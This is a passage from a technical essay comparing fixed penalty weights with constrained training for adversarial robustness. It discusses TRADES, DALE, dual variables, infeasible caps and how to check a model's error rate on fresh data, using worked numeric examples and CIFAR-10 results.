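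Li and colleagues cite work that applies DRO to language models in pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of a network) and alignment. But a gain on the groups or tasks in the training objective does not establish a gain on shifts outside them. Li and colleagues also regard DRO's sensitivity to outliers as a critical barrier to wider use, and large collections of text probably contain outliers. The 2026 survey of foundation models found that broad training has not removed the underlying problem either.

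Pretraining may be most useful for tables when it supplies knowledge that the columns lack. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to turn each row into a list of numbers that reflects what the columns mean. The developer can add a description of the place, which may partly make up for missing variables. For example, if the columns give only a person's job and education, one sentence can add that most people where the person lives speak Spanish. The paper tests the approach on 7,650 shifts between places. The improvement in its title refers to adapting a model to its new location, not to training one model in advance for every location.

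## Does a constraint do more than a fixed penalty?

A developer who trains for robustness has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for it. The developer can add a robustness penalty to the clean loss with a fixed weight, or cap one of the losses and let a dual variable adjust the weight during training. The second option is more complicated, so it should offer something that a well-chosen fixed weight does not.

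### TRADES and its fixed weight

A standard example of the penalty approach is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from the split of worst-case error described earlier:

worst-case error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the gap between worst-case risk and ordinary risk, and it comes entirely from inputs near the decision boundary. Weighting ordinary risk and boundary error equally gives worst-case risk, and other weights put more emphasis on one kind of error.

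In an example from the paper, the weight on the boundary error determines which of two classifiers is preferred. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between narrow strips of width ε. A classifier that gets every strip right has a clean error of 0, but a change of at most ε can move any input into a strip with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error. With weight w on the boundary error, the first classifier's total is w and the second's is 0.5, so raising w from slightly below 0.5 to slightly above it switches the preference from the first to the second.

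Counts of errors give gradient descent nothing to follow, so TRADES replaces both terms with smooth losses:

minimise over h: E[ ℓ(h(x), y) + w · maximum over δ in Δ of D(h(x+δ), h(x)) ]

D measures how far the prediction on the changed input is from the prediction on the original. It does not involve the correct answer y, so a developer can also compute this term on unlabelled data. The search for δ works as in adversarial training, except that it has to start a tiny random distance from x, because D has zero gradient at x.

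For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a closely related objective gives an upper bound on how far the worst-case error exceeds the lowest possible clean error. The bound holds for every positive value of the parameter that sets the balance, so the theorem does not help a developer choose w. They instead trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights, including these:

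| Weight w | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 raises accuracy under attack by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, whereas going from 3 to 5 raises accuracy under attack by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by two.

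### When a weight and a cap select the same model

If both losses are convex, capping the clean loss and penalising it with a fixed weight can give the same solution. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, a clean loss of θ² and a perturbed loss of (1−θ)². With a cap of 0.09 on the clean loss, the lowest perturbed loss is at θ = 0.3. Minimising the perturbed loss plus w times the clean loss gives θ = 1/(1+w), which is also 0.3 if w is about 2.33. A weight of 2 would break the cap, and a weight of 3 would make the perturbed loss higher than the cap requires. The right weight is the optimal dual variable, which the developer learns only by solving the capped problem.

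Without convexity there may be no right weight. Suppose a developer can choose among three models and will accept a clean error of at most 15%:

| Model | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 60% |
| Q | 12% | 57% |
| R | 18% | 50% |

Model Q is the most robust model that meets the cap, but no weight w selects it when we minimise the attacked error plus w times the clean error. Q has a lower sum than P only if w is below 0.5, and a lower sum than R only if w is above 1.17. The weighted sum is lowest for R when w is below 0.83 and for P when w is above it.

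Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. They state the general rule that a fixed penalty weight can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, so it misses any point where the curve lies above that envelope.

An adjustable weight does not fix this by itself. In the example, the dual variable rises while training selects R, passes 0.83, then falls while training selects P, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues report the same failure in a continuous example, where the plain method does not converge. When they damped the updates by adding extra weight in proportion to the current violation, the method found the right answer at every cap they tested. Damping the updates this way is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which also penalises the square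 of the violation.

A fixed penalty can also select Q if it applies only to the excess over the cap. R exceeds the cap by 3 points, so a penalty above 2.33 per point of excess makes R worse than Q, and P is already worse than Q. The position paper excludes such penalties from its criticism. The important difference is therefore whether the training objective includes the cap, and a moving weight is only one way to include it.

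Dents also probably don't matter much for large networks. In the TRADES experiment, no step between neighbouring weights changed clean accuracy by more than 1.8 points, so for any clean accuracy from 82% to 91%, some weight came within a point of it. Random choice removes dents altogether. If the attacker cannot predict the draw, using P for a random quarter of inputs and R for the rest is better than using Q, with a clean error of 15% and an attacked error of at most 52.5%.

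### DALE: the most robust model with an acceptable clean loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, put the cap on the clean loss. Their method, DALE, aims to solve

minimise over h: E[ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x+δ), y) ], subject to E[ℓ(h(x), y)] ≤ c

The Lagrangian is the worst-case risk plus λ times the amount by which the clean risk exceeds c. Both losses always have nonnegative weights, so capping the clean risk never rewards a model for doing worse on clean data, whereas capping the robustness gap can.

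The paper's main theoretical idea is to replace the search for the worst change with an average over harmful ones. The largest loss for an input is also the highest average loss that any distribution of changes can approach. If the distribution may not be too concentrated, the most harmful one gives each change a probability proportional to

max(ℓ(h(x+δ), y) − μ, 0)

where μ is a threshold. Suppose four equally large groups of changes cause losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plain average is 1.5. With μ = 0, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the average loss is 2.33. With μ = 1 it is 2.67, and with μ = 2 only the worst group is left and the average is 3. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust training does not require finding the worst change. This needs a qualification, because a spread-out distribution includes milder changes too, so its average stays below the maximum unless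 the loss is flat at its peak.

DALE uses μ = 0, which makes the probability of a change proportional to its loss. Sampling exactly from this distribution would give little protection in high dimensions. In the earlier linear example, harmful changes were so rare that even if they were a hundred times as likely, a sample would almost never include one, so training would resemble noise augmentation.

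In practice, the sampler is much closer to an attack. It is a form of Langevin sampling that follows the steps of the PGD search, but uses the gradient of the logarithm of the loss and adds a little random noise before taking the signs. Without the noise it would be the usual PGD search, since taking the logarithm does not change the gradient's signs. On CIFAR-10 the noise had a coefficient of 0.0001, and robustness got worse when Robey and colleagues increased it, so most of the robustness probably comes from the search for high losses. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) notes that later work on robust losses also used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random moves and accepts or rejects each one.

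The algorithm updates λ after each pass through the data, as Cerviño and colleagues do, but it uses the clean loss where they use the robustness gap. In the training run the paper plots, the clean loss started above the cap and λ rose for several epochs. Once the model met the cap, λ began to fall and training concentrated on the perturbed loss.

### What the guarantee covers

Robey and colleagues prove two statements that hold with high probability. The first is that the optimal value of the dual problem on the sample differs from the true optimum by at most

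Mα + (1 + λ̄) · ζ

where M is the steepest slope of the loss, λ̄ is the larger of two optimal dual variables (for the sample and for an idealised class of models) and ζ is the sampling error. The number α measures how closely a single model can imitate a mixture of two others. With M = 1, α = 0.01, λ̄ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.04. The second statement is that, at the optimal λ, at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian has a true clean risk of at most c + ζ.

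The proof assumes that the loss is convex and bounded, and that some model meets the cap with room to spare. It also assumes that sample averages are close to true risks for every model in the class, for both the clean loss and the worst-case loss. This last assumption is strong for the worst-case loss. For instance, it fails in the simple class that Montasser and colleagues constructed, where no proper learner succeeds.

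The paper presents this as an advantage over penalties. Chamon and Ribeiro likewise argue that classical learning theory gives guarantees for a weighted sum of losses but not for its parts. A weighted sum of 0.9 on new data could include a clean loss that is much too high. However, if sample averages are reliable for every model and for both losses, they are also reliable for a model trained with a fixed weight. Its developer can compute the sample average of each loss and know that it is accurate to within ζ. But training with a fixed weight includes no procedure for steering the clean loss towards c.

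As with the cap on the robustness gap, training may also return a minimiser that violates the cap. In the three-model example at λ = 0.83, R and P both minimise the Lagrangian, but R violates the cap. P meets it, but its attacked error is 60%, above the dual optimum of 52.5%. The first statement concerns only optimal values and does not limit the attacked loss of the model in the second.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, explain why this problem is hard to remove. Without convexity, duality relies on splicing, which requires a very rich class of functions, whereas reliable sample averages require a limited one. Earlier work used one fixed class for both purposes, which leaves an error such as Mα that no amount of data can reduce. Rahimi and colleagues instead use kernel functions, which can approximate any function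 in a much richer class, and let the permitted complexity grow slowly with the sample size. The optimal value can then be learned exactly in the limit.

The final model may still miss the cap, because the dual problem determines only an average of the clean risks of several near-optimal models. Rahimi and colleagues show that the remaining violation depends on a single number, which they call the closure–realization gap. This gap is zero if the optimal value of the Lagrangian varies smoothly with λ at the optimum. In the three-model example, the optimal value has a kink there because the best model switches from R to P.

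This theory gives more information than the 2021 guarantee does about when a dual method can return a model that meets its caps. But it covers kernel methods trained to the optimum, and it requires a further condition on how the trained models behave as the sample grows. The sample size it needs also depends on the unknown distribution. A neural network developer cannot use the theory to certify a particular model.

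### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Robey and colleagues compared DALE with other methods on an 18-layer network, and also ran it with λ fixed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES, w = 6 | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, cap 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, cap 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, cap 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE with λ fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
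| DALE with λ fixed at 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| DALE with λ fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

The table does not support their claim that the adaptive updates explain the method's strong robustness. Fixed values of 0.1 and 0.2 are better on both measures than the adaptive version with a cap of 0.5. In a further sweep, a cap of 0.4 gave the same clean accuracy as the fixed value of 0.1 but was 5 points worse under attack. The adaptive version reached higher attacked accuracy with looser caps, but fixed values below 0.1, which they did not try, might have done so too.

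The comparison with TRADES has a similar weakness. In these experiments, DALE replaced the worst-case loss with a divergence between predictions, so its objective was close to that of TRADES. Setting λ = 0.2 corresponds roughly to w = 5, yet DALE with λ fixed at 0.2 was 6 points more accurate on clean images than TRADES with w = 6. Such a large difference between similar objectives probably comes from other details of training, such as the learning rate and the overall scale of the loss.

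The paper also tested TRADES at only one weight. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, w = 2 gave 85.2% and 48.2%, close to DALE's results with a cap of 0.5, but the set-ups differed slightly, so the comparison is approximate.

Small differences in the table mean little because it doesn't report variation between runs. The paper also gives the clean accuracy for a cap of 0.8 as 85.0% in two tables and 83.8% in a third. These results suggest that an adaptive weight reaches about the same trade-offs as a good fixed one. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the leading robust model does far better on both measures.

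### Stating a requirement and tuning a weight

The practical case for constraints is stronger. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a penalty weight has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on the scale of the losses, the model and the task. A cap has the same units as the quantity it limits. In one of their examples, where a developer wants to remove half of a network's parameters, finding a suitable penalty takes seven full training runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow it down, while a constrained method can reach the target in one run.

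Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Among the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to the target gave an accuracy of 74%. When they replaced the fixed weight with a dual variable updated during training, 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes, and accuracy was 84%. The grid was coarse, and they acknowledge that a weight between 1 and 2.15 might have worked. The experiment still shows that a poor guess matters much less for a step size than for a weight. The updates added about 5% to the running time in this test and under 2% in the parameter test.

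For robust classification, having a constraint in meaningful units helps only partly. DALE caps cross-entropy, and a developer who wants 85% clean accuracy cannot tell in advance that this means a cap of about 0.7 or 0.8. Robey and colleagues still had to tune their method, trying several dual step sizes and choosing settings by accuracy under attack on validation data. They also trained for 200 epochs to give λ time to settle.

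A stated cap has a further benefit when other people rely on the model. If a hospital requires a clean error of at most 5%, anyone can check whether a model meets the requirement, and raising the cap to 6% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight can relax the same requirement but look like ordinary tuning. This argument applies only to real requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often more natural for a preference with no clear threshold, and many developers who want "some robustness" have no clear threshold.

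### Caps that no model can meet

A cap can be set too low for any model to meet. No model on the main public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has an attacked error below 26% at the usual perturbation limit, so training with a cap of 10% would probably fail. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that the effect of tightening or relaxing a cap is hard to predict because it depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm.

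If a developer caps the attacked loss at 0.30 but the lowest achievable value is 0.40, the dual variable increases after every epoch without limit, and the clean loss gradually stops influencing training. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a dual variable that never stops growing as a warning that the cap may be infeasible. A cap on clean loss carries less of this risk, because ordinary training shows what is achievable, but it can still be so strict that it leaves no room for robustness. DALE with a cap of 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 93.0% and an attacked accuracy of 1.5%.

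One remedy is to let training relax the cap at a price. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes resilient constrained learning, a method from 2023 that replaces a cap c with c + u and adds a cost of (β/2)u² to the objective. For a given dual variable λ, the best relaxation minimises (β/2)u² − λu, which gives

u = λ/β

The cap loosens more when it is harder to meet. In the example, if β = 10 and the attacked loss settles at 0.45, then u is 0.15 and λ levels off at 1.5 instead of growing without bound.

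At the optimum, u equals the excess over the original cap, so the method amounts to a fixed penalty on the square of the excess. The developer again has to choose a weight, β, but unlike the weight in TRADES, β has no effect on models that meet the cap.

In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) study infeasible constraints in training robots from demonstrations. They argue that such constraints can make training unstable, and use the augmented Lagrangian method to steer towards the closest problem that has a solution. They test this on a toy driving task with a limit on total acceleration and constraints that protect pedestrians. These constraints can conflict even when a safe way to drive exists. A developer would then want to relax the acceleration limit rather than the pedestrian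 protections, so choosing which constraint to relax is partly an ethical decision.

Even if the cap is feasible, the final model may violate it, because training can stop mid-oscillation or meet the cap only on the training data. The developer therefore has to measure the capped loss on fresh examples and leave a margin. If a model must have a clean error of at most 15% and errs on 14.5% of 10,000 new images, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 15.3%, so the test does not show that the model meets the requirement. An error of 14% would be low enough, because the limit would then be 14.8%.

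This check works for clean loss and for average loss under random changes. For a cap on worst-case loss, the developer also needs a verified upper bound, because an attack gives only a lower bound.
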